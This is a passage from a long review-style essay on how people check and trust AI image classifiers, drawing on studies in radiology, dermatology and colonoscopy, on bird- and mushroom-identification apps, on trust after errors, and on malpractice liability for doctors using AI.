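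Radiologists' skill did not reliably predict how much AI helped them either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. But a radiologist who has an unlucky run of unaided cases looks unskilled, and she then seems to improve when she reads the same cases with AI, merely because bad luck rarely repeats itself. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, they could no longer find a reliable link. The size of the AI's own error did predict the benefit, and large errors made radiologists worse.

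Yu's result and the skin studies can both be right. All of Yu's participants were qualified radiologists, while the skin studies compared specialists with people who had little training. Tschandl and colleagues grouped participants by years of experience, so luck on particular cases could not have created their result. But they found a correlation of only −0.18 between experience and benefit, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in benefit. A hospital that gave AI only to its junior staff, expecting them to benefit most, would be relying on a weak tendency.

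In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied ten radiology residents with three to twelve months of breast imaging experience, a stage at which AI seems most likely both to help and to harm. Each resident assessed 223 breasts without AI, then reassessed them four weeks later, when they could see a commercial classifier's output and their own first answers. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings. Measured against the joint opinion of two experts, their sensitivity to suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, while their performance on unsuspicious findings changed little.

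Unlike many users, the residents could check the software against images it had not analysed, because they saw three-dimensional images as well as ordinary mammograms and the software analysed only the ordinary ones. Part of the improvement may have come from looking at the images twice, since no group reread them without AI. The low rate of changes doesn't prove that the residents resisted bad advice, because it includes the readings where the software gave them no reason to change.

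### Do people and machines fail on the same images?

An expert can correct a classifier only on images that she would have read correctly herself. Suppose each misreads 10 images out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, she would be right on about 9 of the 10 images that the classifier gets wrong. If both misread the same 10, she can correct none of them.

Several of the Merlin users assumed that a bird they found hard would be hard for the app too. If so, their own uncertainty is a good warning that the app may be wrong, though they will seldom know the right answer themselves. But the app may also fail on birds they find easy. Experts are most useful for these errors because they can often correct them, but they are also least likely to look for them because they don't expect the app to fail on easy images.

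The evidence is mixed. Taib and colleagues' readers, working alone, found most of the cancers that the software had missed, so they mostly did not share those errors. But on the normal examinations that the software wrongly flagged, the readers working alone had also raised a false alarm 79% of the time. The readers and the software seem to have mistaken much the same normal tissue for cancer. The researchers chose the cases to include many errors, so these figures cannot show how often readers and software make the same errors in ordinary screening.

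By contrast, people often misdiagnose pigmented actinic keratoses, rough patches of skin caused by sun damage that can turn into cancer, while Tschandl and colleagues' classifier did well on them. The classifier's help raised people's accuracy on these lesions by 31.5 percentage points, more than on any other type. The researchers found that the surrounding skin influenced the classifier more for these lesions than for others. That skin always has sun damage too, and the researchers suspect that people miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion.

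A classifier can also make mistakes for reasons that have little to do with how hard a lesion is to diagnose. Tschandl and colleagues' classifier correctly diagnosed 53.9% of photos that patients had taken of themselves, compared with 76.2% of the standard test images. Some of the patients' photos were of poor quality, which would make diagnosis harder for a doctor too. Others showed kinds of lesion missing from the training data, which a dermatologist might recognise at once.

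Weaknesses shared by the user and the software do the most harm because they remove the usual reason to check. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), staff who used software to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Manila said they examined an X-ray more thoroughly when the software disagreed with them and felt more confident when it agreed. This sensible routine misses the mistakes that both make, because nobody looks again when they agree. Gaube and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with wrong advice, which did much more damage than usual on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lung, places where radiologists are known to miss things.

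### What users learn from experience

A user can get better at checking only if she finds out which answers were wrong. If a radiologist in breast screening recalls a healthy woman, further tests will show that it was a false alarm. But if she clears a woman who has cancer, the tumour may not come to light until years later, and the radiologist may never hear of it. Missed cancers are also rare. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, about 1.6 women in every 1,000 developed a cancer between screening rounds, and some of those tumours had presumably not been visible when the women were screened.

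Even users who get complete feedback on each case may not see the overall pattern. Sánchez gives the example of a non-imaging program that warned of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time and could not tally them.

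Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), recommends that radiologists write down one line every time they disagree with the software. After a year, he argues, the notes will show where the software fails in that department. The notes would have to include how each case turned out, because otherwise they would show only who overruled whom. They would also omit every case where the radiologist and the software made the same mistake.

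Correcting a system can distort a user's opinion of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people reviewed images where a simulated system had drawn boxes around objects. Some only marked whether the result was right, and others also adjusted the boxes. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not they believed their corrections were improving it. Everyone thought the system got worse during the session, although its accuracy stayed the same.

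Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the design with texts, asking people to adjust the list of words that best indicated a topic. This time, adjusting the list did not lower trust, and participants thought the system was getting better, which was also false. The researchers argue that changing the words feels less like repairing a fault because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a box is either right or wrong. Pictures and texts differ in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but not settled. If it is right, volunteers who correct an app's species names may come to trust the app less than its accuracy warrants.

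### Whether skill fades

Using the software may also change how well people do without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. According to Sánchez, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only examinations done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards.

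If the software caused that drop, using it may weaken doctors' ability to check its results as well as their ability to work without it. A doctor who finds fewer growths alone will presumably also notice fewer of the ones the software misses.

But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. Sánchez lists the alternative explanations: a trend already under way, seasonal variation, or a change in the kind of patients whom doctors examined without the software. The difference remained after adjusting for other recorded factors, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded ones. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. And the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to having help, which would be easier to reverse.

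Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill, partly because of what researchers measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and reports that most measured short-term performance on a task, which could not reveal a slow decline.

Trainees face a different risk, which Wu calls "never-skilling". Experienced radiologists could lose skills they built by seeing thousands of normal and abnormal images. A trainee whose software does the difficult part from the start may never build those skills, and so may never learn to recognise the software's mistakes. This argument is based on how people learn and still needs to be tested in studies that follow trainees for years.

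Classifiers can also add to what people know. Tschandl and colleagues found that their classifier used the skin around an actinic keratosis, and they then taught medical students to look for sun damage there. The students' share of correct diagnoses for these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. But they learned the clue from researchers who had analysed the classifier's behaviour, not from using the classifier themselves.

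## What is at stake and how the task is set up

Checking an app's answer takes time and effort, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the harm it could prevent. A forager can sensibly rely on an app to label her photos but not to decide what is safe to eat, even though the app is equally likely to be right in both cases.

### When a check is worth making

Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $L$ the loss if the user acts on a wrong answer, $d$ the chance that a check catches an error, and $c$ the cost of checking. The answer is wrong with probability $1-p$. A check then catches the error with probability $d$ and saves her $L$. She should therefore check when

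$$d(1-p)L > c$$

The check misses some errors, so she should still expect a loss of $(1-d)(1-p)L$. If that loss is greater than the benefit of acting, she should *abstain*, meaning not act on the answer.

The table applies the rule to a garden bird and a mushroom meal. All values are in minutes of the user's time and are invented for illustration.

| | Garden bird | Mushroom, novice checks | Mushroom, pharmacist checks |
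|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the answer is right, $p$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Loss if wrong, $L$ | 2 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance a check catches an error, $d$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Cost of checking, $c$ | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Benefit of acting | 5 | 120 | 120 |
| Loss the check prevents | 0.09 | 500 | 4,995 |
| Loss still expected afterwards | 0.01 | 4,500 | 5 |
| Best choice | Accept unchecked | Don't eat it | Have it checked, then eat it |

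Checking would take the birder a minute and save her about five seconds, so she should accept the name. She should check only if a mistake would lose her more than about 22 minutes, or if the answer had less than a 44% chance of being right. The second condition would explain why some Merlin users accepted the app's names for common birds but double-checked rare ones.

The novice forager should check, since a minute's work prevents an expected loss of 500. But her check misses nine errors out of ten, and the remaining loss far exceeds the value of a meal, so she still should not eat. A better app would hardly help her, because with a check that weak, the app would have to be right about 99.9% of the time before she should eat. A better check would change the decision, even if it took an hour.

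A loss of 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks, can be roughly compared with figures in Food Safety News' *Hundreds poisoned by mushrooms in France* (2025). Of 1,363 people who contacted French poison centres with symptoms between July and December 2024, 41 had severe poisoning, and three of those died. If each death took away 30 years of life, the deaths alone average about 35,000 minutes lost per person with symptoms. Many misidentified mushrooms are also harmless, which lowers the average loss per wrong name further. The novice should still abstain unless that average falls below about 2,700 minutes, or about two days.

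The rule does not account for checks that wrongly reject correct answers, or for users, such as radiologists, who cannot abstain. Because $d$ is the chance of catching the errors that the software actually makes, it is low when the user and the software tend to misread the same images.

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on what the answer is. 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), an article by a fact-checking service in Hangzhou, describes two people who asked AI about food. A woman in Hong Kong found an unfamiliar crab in a cooked dish and threw the dish away after an AI tool identified the crab as a highly poisonous species. A man in Zhejiang ate wild mushrooms that an AI tool had identified as safe, and ended up in intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown. If the tool had been wrong about the crab, the woman would only have wasted a meal. People therefore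 need to check an answer of "safe" before acting on it, but can usually accept "poisonous" unchecked.

For this reason, the share of correct names is a poor guide to how dangerous an app is. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management*, a review of tools for dealing with snakebite, describes a test of one snake app on 24 photos. The app named two snakes correctly, failed to detect a snake in five photos, gave the wrong venomous species for seven, and wrongly called the snake non-venomous in ten. Someone given the wrong venomous species would still have kept away from the snake, but someone told it was non-venomous could have picked it up or ignored a bite.

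### Poisonings after AI identification

Reporters have linked a specific AI answer to a specific meal in a few Chinese cases from 2026. *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a family of three in Guizhou who fell ill in July after an AI tool called their wild mushrooms non-toxic. The man in Zhejiang is a second case. Neither report names the tool or the mushroom species.

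*AI识别蘑菇的准确率有多高？* (街巷攻略, 2026), a less reliable account from a self-published column, describes a man in the Zhejiang city of Zhuji who went into intensive care and is probably the same man. It adds the case of a nine-year-old boy in Wuhan whose family also relied on AI and ate mushrooms containing amatoxins, the poisons in death caps. Without a stronger source, the Wuhan case is best treated as unconfirmed.

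French poison centres received reports of nearly 500 mushroom poisonings in September and more than 200 in the first weeks of October, according to Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a government notice from October. The notice says that apps contributed to the confusion "in some cases" but gives no number, so the link between these totals and apps is uncertain. It advises people not to eat mushrooms that only an app has identified. Landais (2026), in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*, extended the warning to ChatGPT.

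*Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) reported a stronger warning in November. The Bordeaux poison centre had recorded 211 cases in its region in October, compared with 74 a year earlier, and its head, Magali Labadie, wants people to stop using apps altogether to decide whether the mushrooms they pick are safe to eat. Leduc blames the increase directly on digital tools but does not say how many patients had used one.

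An older count suggests that apps cannot explain most of the rise. According to The Connexion (2023), poison centres recorded 1,923 poisonings in the second half of 2022 and implicated apps in 30 (1.6%), two of them fatal. At the same rate, apps would account for three or four of the 211 cases around Bordeaux. Even if the share had grown tenfold, they would account for about 33, while the increase was 137. The true share could be higher than recorded, since staff treating a poisoned caller may not ask how she identified the mushroom.

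Weather is an obvious alternative explanation. French cases in August 2023 were twice the previous year's level, which Euronews (2023) attributed to rain that had brought the season forward. The totals also depend on how many mushrooms grow and how many people pick them, and both vary from year to year. Many poisonings have nothing to do with identification, because people also fall ill from edible mushrooms they have stored badly or undercooked.

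The Chinese cases and the French count of 30 show that some people have eaten poisonous mushrooms after an AI tool misidentified them. An increase in such poisonings is still only suspected. The reports also leave out people who asked an app and then decided not to eat the mushroom, including those who avoided a poisonous one because of the app's answer.

### How well apps identify mushrooms

In recent tests, $p$ was well below the 0.95 in the table. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a test of 12 identification tools on more than 100 photos of nearly 60 species, published in the journal *npj Science of Food*. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, and one tool identified a mushroom as an apple.

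Laboratory figures can look much better. *Combination Ensemble and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for High-Accuracy Classification* reports 97.4% accuracy for a combination of three neural networks. But the test covered only 24 species, all edible, so it could not measure how often the system would mistake a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, the error a forager needs to know about. Even if the 97.4% is taken at face value, the novice in the table would still have an expected loss of more than 2,300 minutes after her check.

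Part of the problem is that a photo may not show the features needed to identify a mushroom. The experts interviewed by 张 compared a deadly white amanita with an edible termite mushroom, also whitish. The amanita has a ring around its stem and a cup at the base. The termite mushroom has no ring, and its long root reaches down to an insect nest. A photo taken from above can miss all of these features. A forager can dig up the whole mushroom to check for them, but only if she knows they matter.

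Most people probably do not. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, German laypeople correctly named an average of two of 12 local species and judged edibility correctly for 36%. They had no field guide, so the result does not measure how many of an app's errors they would catch, but it makes a low value of $d$ plausible.

### Do people weigh the stakes?

The families who ate the mushrooms presumably knew that mushrooms can kill, or they would have had no reason to ask. They seem to have understood $L$ and overestimated $p$. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that apps can give false reassurance, which may lead people to eat a dangerous mushroom or delay seeking help once they feel ill. Delay makes the same mistake more harmful. Chatbots often add a caution to their answers. When the fact-checkers in Hangzhou sent one mushroom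 photo to several AI tools, they got conflicting answers, but all included a safety warning. A user who asks only one tool does not see the conflict, and she cannot use a warning that comes with every answer to tell which answers are wrong.

Merlin users asked to imagine a sick bird considered how much they could rely on the app mostly in terms of difficulty and alternatives. To isolate the effect of stakes, an experiment has to keep the classifier the same and change only the consequences of its errors. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this.

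The 364 participants, recruited online in September 2024, played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators looking for images harmful to children. Each saw 14 images with a simulated classifier's verdicts. In three quarters of the conditions, exactly one verdict was wrong, and it was always a false alarm, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous.

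Freel and colleagues varied the severity and timing of the error. Its severity was rated high or low by 117 other people. The error came first, last or at a random point in between, and a control group saw no error. With two roles, two levels of severity and four kinds of timing, counting the control, there were 16 conditions of about 23 people each. At the end, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

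| Condition | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Low-severity conditions | 3.27 |
| High-severity conditions | 3.03 |
| Error on the first image | 3.11 |
| Error on the last image | 3.01 |
| Low-severity error on the last image | 3.35 |
| High-severity error on the last image | 2.72 |

A severe error at the end reduced trust the most. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," wrote one participant. People who saw a mild error at the end trusted the classifier more than the average participant did. When Freel and colleagues excluded the groups that saw no error, severity and timing each still affected trust, but the evidence that they reinforce each other was weaker ($p = 0.08$, where $p$ now means the p-value).

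Severity by itself had a small effect. Freel and colleagues report that it explained about 4% of the variation in trust that other factors did not, but their test statistic implies closer to 1%. Including the control groups in the comparison probably dilutes the effect, because the researchers labelled these groups high or low severity although nobody in them saw an error.

The role people played had no significant overall effect on trust. Freel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that high stakes make people less forgiving, because the significant differences between conditions all occurred in the military setting. A severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points there, compared with no error, and by a non-significant 0.55 points in the social media setting. But with groups this small, the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. Participants' comments give the conclusion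 some support, since those in the military role wrote more often about serious consequences.

Users can reasonably consider how severe errors are, because a classifier whose mistakes do more harm deserves less reliance even if it makes no more of them. Giving weight to when errors occur is harder to justify, because one error in 14 images is the same evidence about $p$ whether it comes first or last, unless the user has reason to think the classifier is getting worse.

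In the experiment, participants gave ratings after a session of about 14 minutes. They never had to decide whether to act on a verdict and lost nothing when one was wrong, so by the definitions used earlier, many of the ratings reflect confidence more than trust. Because every error was a false alarm, the results do not show how people react to a missed threat.

### Trust after a mistake

After an error on the first image, 13 images remained on which the classifier could regain participants' trust. One participant in the social media role wrote that it went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another participant who had seen an early error was not reassured by the correct verdicts that followed, reasoning that the classifier could make substantial mistakes and that people should therefore always check it.

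These comments suggest that trust can recover, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Averaged over both roles and both levels of severity, people who saw the error first rated their trust only 0.10 points higher than people who saw it last. For severe errors in the military setting, Freel and colleagues list no significant difference between an early error and a late one. They asked about trust only once, so they did not observe anyone's trust falling and rising again. People who saw the error last saw no correct verdicts after it, and ten more might have raised their ratings too.

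Freel and colleagues discuss earlier research with mixed results. In one study, people trusted a robot less when it failed at the end of a task than when it failed earlier. In another, severe errors at the start reduced trust more than severe errors at the end. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people continued to rely on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure. Apparently, people can keep relying on a system after their trust in it falls, or their trust may fall less than one would expect.

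One can also ask how fast trust *should* recover. A simple formula from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next answer is right as

$$\frac{\text{right answers} + 1}{\text{all answers} + 2}$$

The formula assumes that the user began with no opinion and that the classifier does not change. For a user who has seen 14 right answers, the estimated accuracy is 94%. For one who has seen 13 right and one wrong, it is 87.5%, and that user needs to see 16 more right answers to reach 94%. A single mistake should therefore matter a good deal to a new user and very little to someone who has seen the app name a thousand birds. Anyone who uses the formula has to know which answers were right.

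### Rare targets, false alarms and haste

When a target is as rare as cancer is in screening, most flags are wrong even if the classifier is good. Rarity also makes people worse at finding the target themselves. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

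In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect among specialists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

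These radiologists had no AI, but the result bears on how well they could check one. If a classifier misses a cancer, the radiologist has to find it herself, and her chance of doing so falls from 88% to 70% when cancers are rare. Most experiments on wrong suggestions used image sets rich in cancers or errors, so they may overestimate how many missed cancers a radiologist would catch on an ordinary day, although the radiologists in them also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

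Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore flags. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students perform a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a second display. Frequent false alarms harmed their performance more than frequent misses did. Students who got many false alarms responded less when the alarm sounded and relied less on its silence, while students whose alarm often failed to sound seemed to change only how they treated its silence. The task used gauges rather than photographs, so the finding may not fully apply to radiologists.

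Ignoring a flag because most flags are wrong can be a mistake. If 10% of flags are right, acting on all of them produces nine false alarms for every real case. That is still better than ignoring them all if a missed case does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A radiologist can overlook this because she hears about her false alarms more reliably than about the cancers she missed.

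False alarms may harm other people. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of people, worried by a quick AI search, have overloaded French poison centres since the summer. They often asked about things such as eating mouldy food, and the article does not say how many of their questions involved photos. A call takes a worried person a few minutes, so it makes sense for her under the checking rule. But it also takes up a line that someone with a real poisoning may need.

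Under time pressure, checking one image leaves less time for the next, and a hurried check catches fewer errors. Both effects should lead people to check less and very likely to make more mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. AI advice improved the experts' estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more serious, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in the number of reversals.

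### When a private guess becomes a record

The setting can also change who is harmed by a mistake. A Merlin user who keeps a wrong name in her own notes harms nobody else. In July 2026 the Cornell Lab of Ornithology announced a link between Merlin and eBird. A name that Merlin suggested can now more easily enter eBird's records, which scientists use to study where birds live and how their numbers change.

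Suppose the birder's own loss from a wrong name is still two minutes, but misleading researchers and occupying the volunteers who review records adds another 48. With the same values of $p$ and $d$ as in the table, a one-minute check now prevents an expected loss of 2.25 minutes. The check is worth making when everyone's losses are counted, but it saves the birder herself only 0.09 of a minute. She will check if she cares about the records or her standing among other birders, and otherwise has little reason to.

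The lab asks users to check Merlin's suggestions anyway, and to keep their own identification if they still disagree. The second request matters because eBird is most useful when its records are independent. If thousands of people copy the same wrong name, their mistakes do not cancel out and can look like a real change in the bird's range. Merlin also uses eBird sightings to estimate which species are likely at a given place and date, so false records that pass review could make the same mistake more likely next time.

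Unlike the forager, a birder who cannot decide on a species can submit a broader entry to eBird, such as "gull sp." for a gull of unknown species. This lets her report what she is sure of and leave out the part that only the recognition app supplied.

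## Reputation, colleagues and legal liability

Users who cannot check an answer, or have no time to, can still judge a system by who made it or endorses it. Some of Merlin's users relied on the reputation of its developer, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. Radiologists have more to go on, including the developer, the regulator that approved the software, the hospital that bought it and the colleagues who already use it. Courts decide who pays for a mistake, so a doctor may follow or ignore a classifier solely to avoid liability.

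### From a good name to a right answer

"The maker is reputable, so this answer is right" skips several steps. In full, the argument runs:

1. The maker has a good reputation.
2. So the maker is honest and means well.
3. So its classifier did well on the maker's test images.
4. So the classifier does well on images like the user's.
5. So its answer for this image is right.

A good reputation is fairly safe evidence of good intentions, since a respected university or hospital has a lot to lose by cheating. Good intentions are weaker evidence of accuracy. In Mayer's terms, inferring accuracy from them treats integrity and benevolence as if they were ability. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 cancer care professionals and one expert in developing medical AI. They heard about an in-house development project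 that did poorly against commercial products, even though the people behind it presumably wanted the best for their patients.

A model that is accurate on its maker's images may be less accurate on the user's because of distribution shift. One participant had tried pathology models that worked well on one group of patients but would "behave in a crazy way" on tissue slides from elsewhere.

Even a classifier that does well on the user's kind of image gets some of those images wrong. The maker's reputation is the same for every answer, so it cannot help a user, such as a radiologist, tell which ones are wrong.

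If each of these four inferences had a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones held, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. The answer might still be right when one of them fails, since even a mediocre classifier gets many images right. But reputation is a much better reason to try a system than to accept one of its answers.

### What 18 radiologists look for

In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists, typically for half an hour, about what affects their trust in AI. The radiologists worked at the Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam or the City Hospital of Zurich. All had experience with AI, and seven had helped to train, test or develop it.

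| Factor | Radiologists who named it |
|---|---|
| Running time and time saved | 18 (100%) |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 (94%) |
| Institution behind the tool | 16 (89%) |
| Ease of use | 13 (72%) |
| Evidence of performance, such as trials | 11 (61%) |
| Colleagues' opinions | 10 (56%) |
| Clinicians' part in developing or testing it | 10 (56%) |
| Transparency | 9 (50%) |

These percentages do not rank the factors by importance. The interviewers had a list of topics that included the developer's reputation. When the subject came up, 16 people agreed that it mattered, but this is weak evidence of how much. Most of the radiologists did rank accuracy first. Time affected their willingness to use a tool more than their trust in it. Two said they would not use even a very accurate tool if it took eight or ten minutes per scan, while three would give up some time if patients benefited.

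The radiologists preferred tools from large universities, university hospitals and non-commercial research groups to those from private companies. One wanted development to be "free of commercial bias", a concern about benevolence. They also trusted a tool more if reputable hospitals had adopted it, a major radiological society had endorsed it, or it had official European certification. Two said a good reputation might persuade them to try a system, but its accuracy would decide whether they kept using it. One of the two would trust a small company's product just as readily if it worked well.

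Half of the radiologists also wanted to know which patients had supplied the training data. They expected a tool to do better if those patients resembled their own. This information would help users judge how much the maker's images differ from theirs, which they can't learn from reputation.

The radiologists used "transparency" to mean both knowing who had made the tool and understanding how it reached its conclusions. Few wanted full technical details. Many compared AI with a CT or MRI scanner, which they understand well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

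The preference for universities and hospitals may partly reflect the sample, since all 18 participants worked at university hospitals. Chupetlovska and colleagues also note that volunteers were probably more interested in AI than most radiologists. The interviews recorded what people said they valued, so a radiologist who named accuracy might in practice follow whichever tool her department head liked.

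### Trust built inside a department

Radiology staff at one Swedish hospital seem to have based their trust in AI software more on using it than on its maker's name. Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, interviewed seven radiologists, four radiologic technologists and a physician assistant in a department of 40. The software marks possible abnormalities on scans, such as blood clots in the lungs that nobody was looking for. The researchers concluded that these staff trusted it highly, and cared little that they could not see how it worked, because it had performed consistently over time.

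One radiologist described how that trust developed: "I do my review in parallel, and if it matches, you gain trust." A match is better evidence than a developer's reputation because it comes from the department's own scans and a reading the software did not influence. But the two results can also match because the radiologist and the software missed the same clot.

The department had also tested the software on its own cases before adopting it. A radiologist put the number of cases at "a hundred or up to a thousand", and a larger test would give a more precise estimate of the software's sensitivity. If 10 of 100 scans contain a clot and the software finds nine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If 100 of 1,000 scans contain a clot and it finds 90, the interval is about 82% to 95%.

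Local testing can still miss problems. Khumalo and Alaqra heard of a commercial product that produced too many false positives in routine use, even though the hospital had validated it first. They do not give the cause, but the test set may have held a larger share of cancers than the clinic's usual workload, and so fewer normal scans for the software to flag by mistake.

Trust was more mixed among the people Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed. Some doubted they could judge a tool's quality, and others used AI but would not trust it "blindly". They said experience with a tool, scientific evidence, certification and testing in their own setting made them more willing to trust it. Some did not need to know how a tool worked, and one suggested reason was that clinicians can look at the image and judge for themselves. That is less reassuring given the experiments in which radiologists could see the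 image and still followed wrong suggestions.

The two Swedish research teams measured different things. Nilsen and colleagues studied one product in one department, and they warn that enthusiasts may have been more likely to volunteer. Khumalo and Alaqra spoke to people who used, tested or were only considering a variety of tools. People can have high trust in one product that works and still be cautious about AI in general.

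Colleagues mattered in both studies. Radiologists in the Swedish department had pushed for the software themselves, lectured on it and answered questions, and a technologist said their involvement had made people feel secure from the start. Khumalo and Alaqra describe a case in which radiologists resisted a tool because nobody had told them about it early enough, even though other institutions had accepted it. The way a hospital introduces software does not change the software's accuracy, so trust or distrust based only on the introduction is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test. The Swedish technologist's trust is partly defensible, though, because the radiologists would probably have complained about a bad product.

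A colleague's recommendation has one clear advantage over the developer's reputation because the colleague has used the tool on the same machines and patients. But colleagues can report only the mistakes they noticed, and their opinions may share a source. If ten radiologists trust a tool because the same enthusiast recommended it, an eleventh who asks all ten learns little more than by asking one. Wide adoption has the same weakness. Hundreds of American hospitals were using one sepsis program before anyone tested it independently.

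Official approval does not fill all these gaps. A participant in Khumalo and Alaqra's study pointed out that Swedish institutions must notify the national Medical Products Agency before they evaluate an AI tool on new patients, but not when they buy one and put it into use. A hospital can therefore use a tool without evaluating it first. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees only software that counts as a medical device, which excludes other AI used in hospitals.

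### How liability separates reliance from trust

Liability can change a doctor's decisions even when her estimate of the patient's risk stays the same. Suppose a radiologist thinks that missing a cancer does 50 times as much harm as recalling a healthy woman. She should then recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above about 2%. If missing a cancer that the software flagged would also expose her to a lawsuit, and she weighs that as heavily as the harm to the patient, the ratio rises to 100 to one. She will then recall any flagged woman whose chance of cancer is above about 1%.

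If she puts the chance of cancer on a flagged scan at 1.5% after taking the flag into account, she would clear the woman in the first situation and recall her in the second. She trusts the classifier equally in both, although a log of her decisions would show more reliance on it in the second.

Legal scholars at first worried about the opposite pressure. American malpractice law tends to favour standard care, so Price and colleagues argued that it might deter doctors from following an AI's unusual recommendation, even if they trusted the AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this idea on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added Germans, including 248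 physicians. German courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so physicians there play something like the role of an American jury.

All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

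| What the doctor did | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it, but judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally reasonable. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so this comparison combines the effects of disagreeing with the AI and departing from standard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. Among Americans, agreement raised the doctor's rating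 by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it clearly raised the rating only when the dose was nonstandard, and among German laypeople only when the dose was standard.

The AI's support therefore seems to protect a doctor somewhat, although the effects are small and every average is on the "reasonable" side of the scale. The case involved choosing a dose rather than reading an image, and it left open whether the AI's advice would have been better for the patient. By contrast, a patient whose radiologist dismissed a correct flag can point out that the software was right.

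### What mock jurors punish

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how people judge radiologists' legal liability in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. In both stories the patient was harmed and the radiologist was sued. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

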